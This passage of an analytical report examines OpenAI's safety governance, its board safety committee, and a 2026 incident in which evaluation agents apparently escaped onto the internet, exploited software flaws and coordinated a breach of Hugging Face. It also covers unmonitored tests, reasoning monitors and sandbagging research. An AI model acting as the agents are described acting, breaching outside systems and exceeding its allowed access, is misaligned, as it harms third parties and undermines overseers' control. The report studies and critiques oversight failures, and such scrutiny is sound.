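| July 11–13 | Agents compromised Hugging Face | No response yet |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly | OpenAI had not yet connected it to its own models |
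| July 19 | A new security alert | Staff investigated and began stopping the evaluation runs |
| July 20–21 | Staff connected the activity to Hugging Face | OpenAI told Hugging Face, then the public |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff had traced the June alert to the right evaluation two weeks before the breach. Not For Private Gain concludes that the breach was foreseeable and avoidable, and quotes an OpenAI employee's admission that "related incidents have been happening for a while".

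OpenAI partly agrees. In its shorter account it wrote that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the technical report only that they "could have". Some allowance for hindsight is fair, because a security team gets many alerts and the ones before an accident look more obvious afterwards. The responders also took several sensible steps in early July, such as revoking the agents' credentials and telling the software's vendor about the flaw.

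The decision to resume the tests on July 7 is harder to defend. The agents had been looking for software flaws because that helped them with their tasks, and fixing one flaw would not remove their reason to look for others. They were back on the internet within a day. OpenAI has since acknowledged that it first understood the incident mainly as a security issue, and only later as a case of models turning to "misaligned strategies" to solve hard tasks.

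OpenAI also had automated monitors that might have caught the problem. It used them to read the written reasoning of many models in training and of most of the agents that did its routine internal coding. It did not run them on the evaluations in the incident, although these were among its most dangerous tests and it had turned off safeguards for them. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The monitors it had in July might have done slightly worse, because OpenAI has since improved them using what it learned from the incident.

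OpenAI then took eight days from the first compromise of Hugging Face's systems to notice the activity. OpenAI says its own security team discovered it, and Not For Private Gain stresses that this happened only after Hugging Face had gone public. Both accounts fit the dates, since OpenAI's internal alert came three days after Hugging Face's announcement.

### What did the committee know?

OpenAI's public statements about the committee's role all concern events after July 19. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was "regularly briefing" the SSC on the new restrictions on its infrastructure and their impact. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the committee was overseeing the company's review. On July 28, OpenAI said it would go over the completed review with the committee and the internal Safety Advisory Group.

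OpenAI has not said whether anyone told the committee about the unauthorized internet access in May, the alert in June or the compromised service in early July. It has also not said whether the committee knew that the evaluations were running without the monitors. The leaders of OpenAI's incident response did not understand the agents' messages at the time, so the directors probably did not either.

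The committee does not seem to have published any findings of its own. OpenAI's shorter account of August 26 covers the causes of the incident and the changes that followed, but does not mention the committee. A full review would have to cover what the directors knew and whether their oversight had failed, so the committee overseeing it would be examining its own conduct.

The outside investigation did not fill this gap. METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study AI risk, published a 91-page analysis of the agents' behaviour on the same day as OpenAI's report. But according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had asked them to examine only July 7 to 13. That period excludes the signs in May, the advice in June, the repairs in early July and the slow recognition afterwards. Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI's own report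 included essentially none of its employees' reasoning. OpenAI says it is still separately reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

Part-time directors can't reasonably be blamed for not stopping a particular test on a Saturday in June, since few company boards make decisions like that. But the settlement gives the SSC the job of overseeing the company's "safety and security processes and practices" in developing models as well as releasing them. Those processes determine whether monitors run on the riskiest tests, who can restart a test after a break-in, and which incidents the directors must hear about.

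OpenAI found several of these processes inadequate. It has promised clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting one. For the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Either the SSC examined the earlier arrangements and accepted them, which was a serious mistake, or it did not examine them, and its oversight was much narrower than the settlement describes. The second seems more likely to me because the public record is almost entirely about releases, but the committee could easily settle the question by saying what it reviewed.

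### The pause in training

OpenAI's response after July 19 disrupted its research and model development. It immediately paused research in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, then reviewed each workload before letting it resume, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). It also stopped reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

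The company told Fortune (2026) that it had "incurred great cost". Experts estimated that computing for the investigation cost only $4 million to $15 million, but the new controls would add about 20 percent to the computing needed for some parts of training. Research delays probably cost more than either.

The incident was only one reason for the pause. OpenAI was also preparing to release Astra, a model it thought might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI confirmed that rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra*, making Astra its first model at that level. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

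None of these accounts describes the SSC ordering the pause. The committee may well have encouraged it, since OpenAI was briefing it regularly, but the public evidence shows managers slowing their own work. That is a good sign for safety practice, but it doesn't show whether the nonprofit could have forced a pause on managers who did not want one.

On August 26 OpenAI wrote that its largest planned training run "remains on hold" while smaller tests provided more evidence that the models were behaving well. The run restarted on August 28, according to Not For Private Gain. The tests may have been almost finished when OpenAI published its account. But restarting the company's largest training run so soon after a loss of control seems like the kind of decision the committee should review, and OpenAI has not said publicly whether the committee did so.

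Some of the tightening has lasted. On November 18 OpenAI said that it now monitored all internal uses of its models that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Two days earlier, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside groups (METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce) would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. If their findings go straight to the SSC, the directors will have a source of information that does not depend on management.

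State and federal officials can demand information that OpenAI has not volunteered. California's attorney general announced an investigation of the incident in early September, and the state later sued. *OpenAI Report Card* notes that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic on October 14. The California lawsuit could reveal what the committee knew if it reaches the exchange of evidence.

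### A year of the agreements

Not For Private Gain and *OpenAI Report Card* have each assessed OpenAI's compliance with the settlement. Their grades deserve some caution because they come from critics who opposed the restructuring or doubted it from the start. But OpenAI has not published a comparable account.

Not For Private Gain's September review rates OpenAI compliant on five of 20 commitments and "presumed compliant" on eight, where it found no sign of a breach but usually had little evidence. It rates three as potentially noncompliant and the other four as partly met, uncertain or not yet due. Ellen Aprill, the nonprofit tax specialist, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to judge how well companies like this are governed because "they're not required to make very much public".

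The commitments that bear most on safety oversight stood as follows by early December 2026.

| Commitment | What is publicly known |
|---|---|
| The SSC can require safeguards or halt a release | Kolter testified to two formal requests for delay |
| Safety decisions consider only the mission | The rule is in the company's certificate; Not For Private Gain doubts that OpenAI followed it before the Hugging Face incident |
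| A second director serves only on the Foundation's board | Christiano's appointment met this about six weeks early |
| The company gives the nonprofit the staff and resources it needs | The agreement is secret, and there is no sign of staff dedicated to overseeing the company |
| The company's board has independent audit, pay and nominating committees | Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation that they exist |
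| Leaders meet the attorneys general regularly | Nothing about the meetings is public |
| The company reports publicly on the mission at least once a year | No report seems to have appeared |

The possible breach of the mission-only rule is the most serious item in the table, but there is little evidence for it. The Hugging Face incident shows that OpenAI made bad safety decisions, but it does not show that anyone made them to please shareholders. Researchers can be careless even when a test has nothing to do with profit.

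The lack of staff is a better-supported complaint. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and those it has announced are for grants and general operations. *OpenAI Report Card* raises the same concern that a few part-time directors cannot do the job alone. Judging by its 2024 announcement, OpenAI would answer that the committee has regular contact with the company's own safety and security teams. That contact helps the directors review a release, because the teams can explain their tests, but it is much less useful for finding out whether those teams made a mistake.

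The Foundation could fix this fairly easily by using its right of access to the company's engineers or by hiring its own. There is no public sign that it has done either.

Taylor's testimony suggests one reason. When a lawyer asked Taylor, who chairs both boards, whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research, he replied that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research, so his reply may not reflect his full views. But the role he described is close to the one OpenAI proposed for the nonprofit in December 2024, before the attorneys general intervened.

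The Foundation still had no chief executive in early September 2026. The settlement does not require one, but without one, no senior person represents the nonprofit full-time in dealings with the company. Altman runs the company day to day, and the directors who oversee him have other jobs.

Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to explain in its annual report when the SSC delayed models, what the committee knew before the Hugging Face incident, and what staff it has. The settlement requires OpenAI only to show progress toward the mission in that report, so the company could comply without answering any of these questions. The first anniversary of the restructuring passed on October 28, 2026. If the report is overdue, California could sue over it.

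## Did safety practice weaken, and was governance the cause?

The Hugging Face incident exposed careless testing in the summer of 2026, but one incident can't show whether OpenAI used to be more careful. The longer record is mixed. Since 2023 OpenAI has broken up several safety teams, apparently failed to meet a large pledge of computing power, and reportedly cut the time it spends testing models. It has also written safety rules it lacked before the board crisis and let more outsiders examine its work.

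| Date | Safety practice | Governance |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI pledges computing power to a new Superalignment team | The old board is in place |
| November 2023 | | The board fires Altman and takes him back |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its first Preparedness Framework | Three directors run an interim board |
| May 2024 | Superalignment closes; OpenAI withdraws exit terms that barred criticism | The board creates the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) |
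| October 2024 | The AGI Readiness team closes | New funding depends on a restructuring |
| April 2025 | The press reports shorter testing; OpenAI rewrites the framework | The plan to end nonprofit control is still pending |
| October 2025 | | The recapitalization and settlement take effect |
| February 2026 | The Mission Alignment team closes | The SSC has a contractual approval right |
| May 2026 | OpenAI publishes its Frontier Governance Framework | |
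| July 2026 | OpenAI's models attack Hugging Face; OpenAI reportedly splits up the Preparedness team | Two bank chiefs join the board |
| November 2026 | OpenAI announces embedded outside assessors | |

### The computing pledge

OpenAI's Superalignment team studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led it. OpenAI gave the team four years to solve the problem and promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023.

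The pledge did not cover computing power that OpenAI bought later, so if the company's total grew tenfold, the promised 20 percent would be only 2 percent of the new total. OpenAI does not seem to have kept even this limited pledge. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that managers had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and that its allocation never came close to the promised level. OpenAI has not published figures that would show whether it kept the pledge.

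Sutskever and Leike resigned that month. OpenAI dissolved the team within days and moved its remaining members into other research groups. Leike wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

### What happened to the other teams?

*OpenAI Report Card* lists four safety teams as dissolved by OpenAI over about two years: Superalignment, AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness. The cases differ greatly, and one is disputed.

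The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on whether it and the rest of the world were prepared for AGI. Its head, Miles Brundage, announced in October 2024 that he was leaving and that the team would close. The team's economists went to work for OpenAI's chief economist, and other members could look for jobs elsewhere in the company. Rosie Campbell, who was on the team, told the jury in the Musk trial that the team had worried especially about a few companies controlling too much of the world's AI. She left because she saw no other job at OpenAI that would let her focus on the work she wanted to do. At least some of the team's work therefore seems to have ended.

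OpenAI's closure of its Mission Alignment team in February 2026 is much weaker evidence of a decline, because the team did not test models. Its six or seven members mostly explained OpenAI's mission to employees and the public. After the closure, the team's leader became the company's "chief futurist" and the others moved to different teams.

The Preparedness team tested models and designed ways to contain catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded it at the end of July 2026, in what the company called streamlining before a stock market listing. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company told Constantin (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026) that it had research leaders for hacking, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

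The two accounts largely agree that senior staff each look after one kind of risk. Nobody appears to have lost a job. Constantin worries that no single team now sees all the risks together. Jain may see them all, but one executive is not a substitute for a team if a model becomes dangerous through a combination of abilities, such as hacking and working alone for days.

By the Financial Times' dates, OpenAI dissolved the team about two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, so the change cannot have caused it. *OpenAI Report Card* instead says the team was dissolved "right before the Hugging Face incident". Not For Private Gain notes that the head of safety systems announced his departure days before the attack, but there is no evidence that this affected the tests.

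### Agreements that kept former staff quiet

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticize the company or mention the promise. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said his shares made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth.

Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back shares. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares. It also dropped the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and released most of those who had already signed.

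These agreements would have made any decline in safety harder to detect. In 2023 the outside directors relied on executives who worked for Altman. Former employees could have been another source of information, but those who had signed risked losing a lot of money if they spoke. Conditions improved when OpenAI withdrew the terms. A year later, twelve former employees asked to file a court brief against the restructuring, which would have been much riskier under the old terms. But OpenAI dropped the terms only after journalists exposed them, and there is no public sign that the board had objected before then.

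### Less time for testing

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to examine its newest models, compared with about six months for GPT-4, released in March 2023. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. The Washington Post had already reported that OpenAI squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week in May 2024 and planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to release.

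A few days after the Financial Times report, OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it had built automated tests that could keep up. Experts would still do slower "deep dives". Some of this is reasonable, because a small update to a well-understood model should not need another six months of testing.

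Automated tests can find only what their designers thought to measure, though. OpenAI's policy treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users later find ways to get more out of it. This makes extra weeks of human testing valuable. Testing time almost certainly fell, but OpenAI does not publish how long it spends testing each model, so outsiders can't tell how much of the loss was offset by better tools.

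### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI had no formal policy for catastrophic risks before the crisis. It published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, although it had formed the team responsible for it in October, before the firing. That version rated models from low to critical on four kinds of risk and barred the release of any model still above "medium" after safeguards.

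The April 2025 version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. It is concerned only with "severe harm", which means that thousands of people are killed or badly injured, or that economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. It has two thresholds:

- **High:** the model significantly increases an existing danger, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before release.
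- **Critical:** the model creates a new kind of danger, for example by helping an expert design a new pathogen. OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, and must "halt further development" until it has specified what they are.

OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under the policy and said it would handle political manipulation through usage rules and by investigating misuse. According to Fortune (2025), some members of the European Parliament were complaining about a similar change in a draft EU code, which had made testing for disinformation risks voluntary. OpenAI also dropped the first version's promise to run a "dedicated workstream" for finding new kinds of risk, but it started research on several newer dangers, such as models that deliberately underperform on tests.

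The most disputed change lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another company releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must also stay more protective than the other company's, and it must share information to support that claim.

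If OpenAI's model refused 99 of every 100 requests for help with a weapon and an equally capable rival model refused only 50, most attackers would use the rival. OpenAI could then argue that refusing only 90 would add little danger and still be much stricter than the rival. The argument has some force, because one company's safeguards cannot stop people from using another company's product. But other companies could reason the same way, until most of the industry was only slightly safer than its most careless member. OpenAI also decides for itself whether the overall risk has increased. It does not appear to have used the clause so far.

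*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, argues that the policy "isn't much of a commitment" because it doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. A dispute in February 2026 exposed a similar weakness. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own policy, and therefore California law, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The policy requires safeguards against model misbehavior before OpenAI widely uses a model with High hacking ability inside the company. OpenAI replied that this requirement applied only if the model could also act alone for long periods. The policy's wording allows either reading, and OpenAI's managers chose between them.

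The policy had its first serious test in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its model Astra. It had reached that conclusion only the night before. OpenAI had promised to update the policy before any model reached that level, but it had not done so since April 2025. It therefore had to work out the safeguards when the model already existed, which Not For Private Gain describes as improvising "at the moment of need". The policy did lead OpenAI to pause a significant number of Astra workloads until they met a new security standard, while others that already met it continued.

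### A second, narrower framework

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its obligations under California's frontier AI law and an EU code of practice. Not For Private Gain calls it a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework. The new framework mostly covers models OpenAI has released, and covers internal use only in some cases where a model might evade oversight. Under it, OpenAI "may" consult outside experts. Its top tier for hacking uses the same definition as Critical in the Preparedness Framework, but it does not require OpenAI to halt development when a model reaches that tier.

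It is broader in other ways. It applies to incidents that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage, a threshold far below the Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm. It also brings back manipulation as a risk, although OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and relies mostly on monitoring after release.

OpenAI (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, so the narrower document does not cancel the older promises. But California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of the framework it publishes under the law, and OpenAI has designated the narrower document as that framework. The promise to halt development is therefore probably harder to enforce than the rest. The law gives every developer the same reason to promise less in the framework it can be fined for violating.

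### How OpenAI's rules compare

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the safety policies of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored governance, another the remaining areas, and two more checked the results for consistency. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that a company "may" do something.

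| Company | Governance score | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 34% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 33% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 18% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 16% |
| Amazon | 21% | 18% |
| Naver | 18% | 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| Meta | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 20% |
| Magic | 10% | 11% |
| Cohere | 7% | 8% |

OpenAI did well relative to a weak field. It scored 90 percent both for having a board safety committee and for its internal Safety Advisory Group, but zero for internal audit and for having an executive in charge of risk. It scored only 25 percent for protecting employees who speak up, because it had a whistleblowing policy but had not promised in the framework to refrain from retaliation. Anthropic scored 90 percent on that criterion, partly for promising not to use agreements that discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly.

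The grades measure companies' written policies, not their conduct. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released a model without the safety report it had promised. They graded OpenAI's April 2025 policy, so the scores don't cover the October settlement. SaferAI had helped write G42's policy, so G42's second place calls for some caution.

### What has improved

OpenAI now publishes far more about its models' dangerous abilities than most AI companies would have considered publishing a few years ago. By April 2025 it had published Preparedness results for GPT-4o, o1, Operator, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5. But the day before it listed these results, it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying the model was not at the frontier.

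The Hugging Face attack led to more openness. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed several other safety incidents and set up a process for reporting them. It also urged California's governor to strengthen the state's AI law with shutdown controls and independent audits, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. Asking for mandatory audits suggests that OpenAI wasn't only trying to escape oversight, although rules that bind every developer also protect it from being undercut by competitors.

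The embedded assessors announced in November 2026 could make the biggest difference. Each of the four groups works on an agreed set of questions and can publish its findings independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. In December 2025, none of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues graded had promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, so this limited independence is progress. It is too early to know what will happen when an assessor wants to publish something that could hurt a launch.

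### Was governance the cause?

The restructuring did not cause most of the losses in safety practice. OpenAI closed Superalignment and AGI Readiness and shortened its testing while the nonprofit's board could still overrule any decision in the company. The exit terms and the disputed safety reviews predated the crisis. The Mendocino Voice reports that Tasha McCauley, a director who left in 2023, testified to growing doubts about whether the board was exercising meaningful oversight as the stakes rose.

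The failed firing is a more plausible cause. It left the board with the same legal powers but little reason to think it could use them against the company's leaders. The board also had no AI safety specialist for nine months, and Superalignment closed during that time. Sutskever had co-led the team and sat on the board. He lost his board seat after helping to fire Altman and reportedly never returned to his normal work, so the crisis deprived the team of its most powerful supporter. But Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities "for quite some time", so the conflict probably began before the firing.

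Competition is the main rival explanation, and it has good evidence behind it, because companies with quite different owners also loosened their promises. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of xAI's and Google DeepMind's safety policies. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed many statements of what it "would" do to what it "may" do, and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind made some of its danger thresholds vaguer, stopped naming the councils responsible for safety decisions, and allowed itself to take competitors' risks into account when deciding on releases. Anthropic had the highest governance score and a trust meant to protect its mission, yet in February 2026 it removed its promise to pause development even if its rivals did not pause, though it explained its reasons at length.

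Similar accidents have happened at companies with different governance. Anthropic's and Meta's models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems in 2026, though Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's incident the most serious. The Anthropic and Meta cases came from a vendor's faulty setup, while OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws and coordinated their attack.

AI companies read and copy one another's policies, which weakens these comparisons. OpenAI wrote that its new reports paralleled Anthropic's and that Meta's framework had informed its criteria. If one company relaxes a rule because its board is weak, others may follow to stay competitive, and to outsiders every case, including the first, will look like a response to competition.

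Competition also doesn't excuse OpenAI's governance, because the nonprofit was supposed to resist competitive pressure. If OpenAI gave way at about the same rate as companies without a nonprofit in control, its structure did not cause the pressure but provided little protection against it. The scores are weak evidence to the contrary, since Anthropic and OpenAI, which both have bodies meant to guard a mission, wrote stronger governance rules than Google DeepMind or Meta. The structure may have helped, or founders who worried about safety may have chosen both the structure and the rules.

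The exit agreements and OpenAI's handling of the computing pledge are harder to blame on competition. Competition didn't force OpenAI to threaten former employees' shares. It explains why managers wanted computing power for products, but OpenAI already faced strong rivals when it made the pledge. A board that took the pledge seriously could have asked for quarterly figures and insisted that managers meet it.

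Campbell's testimony touches on both explanations. She said OpenAI became less focused on research and more on products during her years there, which fits the competition explanation. She also said she was concerned that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones, which is a complaint about governance. She thought OpenAI's mission would be "difficult to achieve" without the kind of work the closed safety teams had done.

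On cross-examination, Campbell agreed that commercial products needed enormous computing power, such as Microsoft supplied, but said that it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". OpenAI's defence depends on the opposite view, that it must stay at the frontier to influence how AGI turns out, in which case some loss of caution may be necessary for it to have any influence. If Campbell is right, the board could have accepted slower growth and kept more of the safety work. She was a witness for Musk's side, and her testimony does not establish that the new directors caused her team to close or even discussed it.

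The board's records would help separate the two explanations. If directors knew that Superalignment lacked computing power and that testers had only days, and accepted this to keep up with rivals, then an informed board gave way to competition. If nobody told them, OpenAI's governance failed before they had a choice to make. A more recent decision could provide the same test. The Information reported in September 2026 that Astra used a technique that made it smarter and cheaper to run but harder to monitor. By then the SSC had a contractual right to approve safety decisions, so its minutes should record a discussion of that trade-off.
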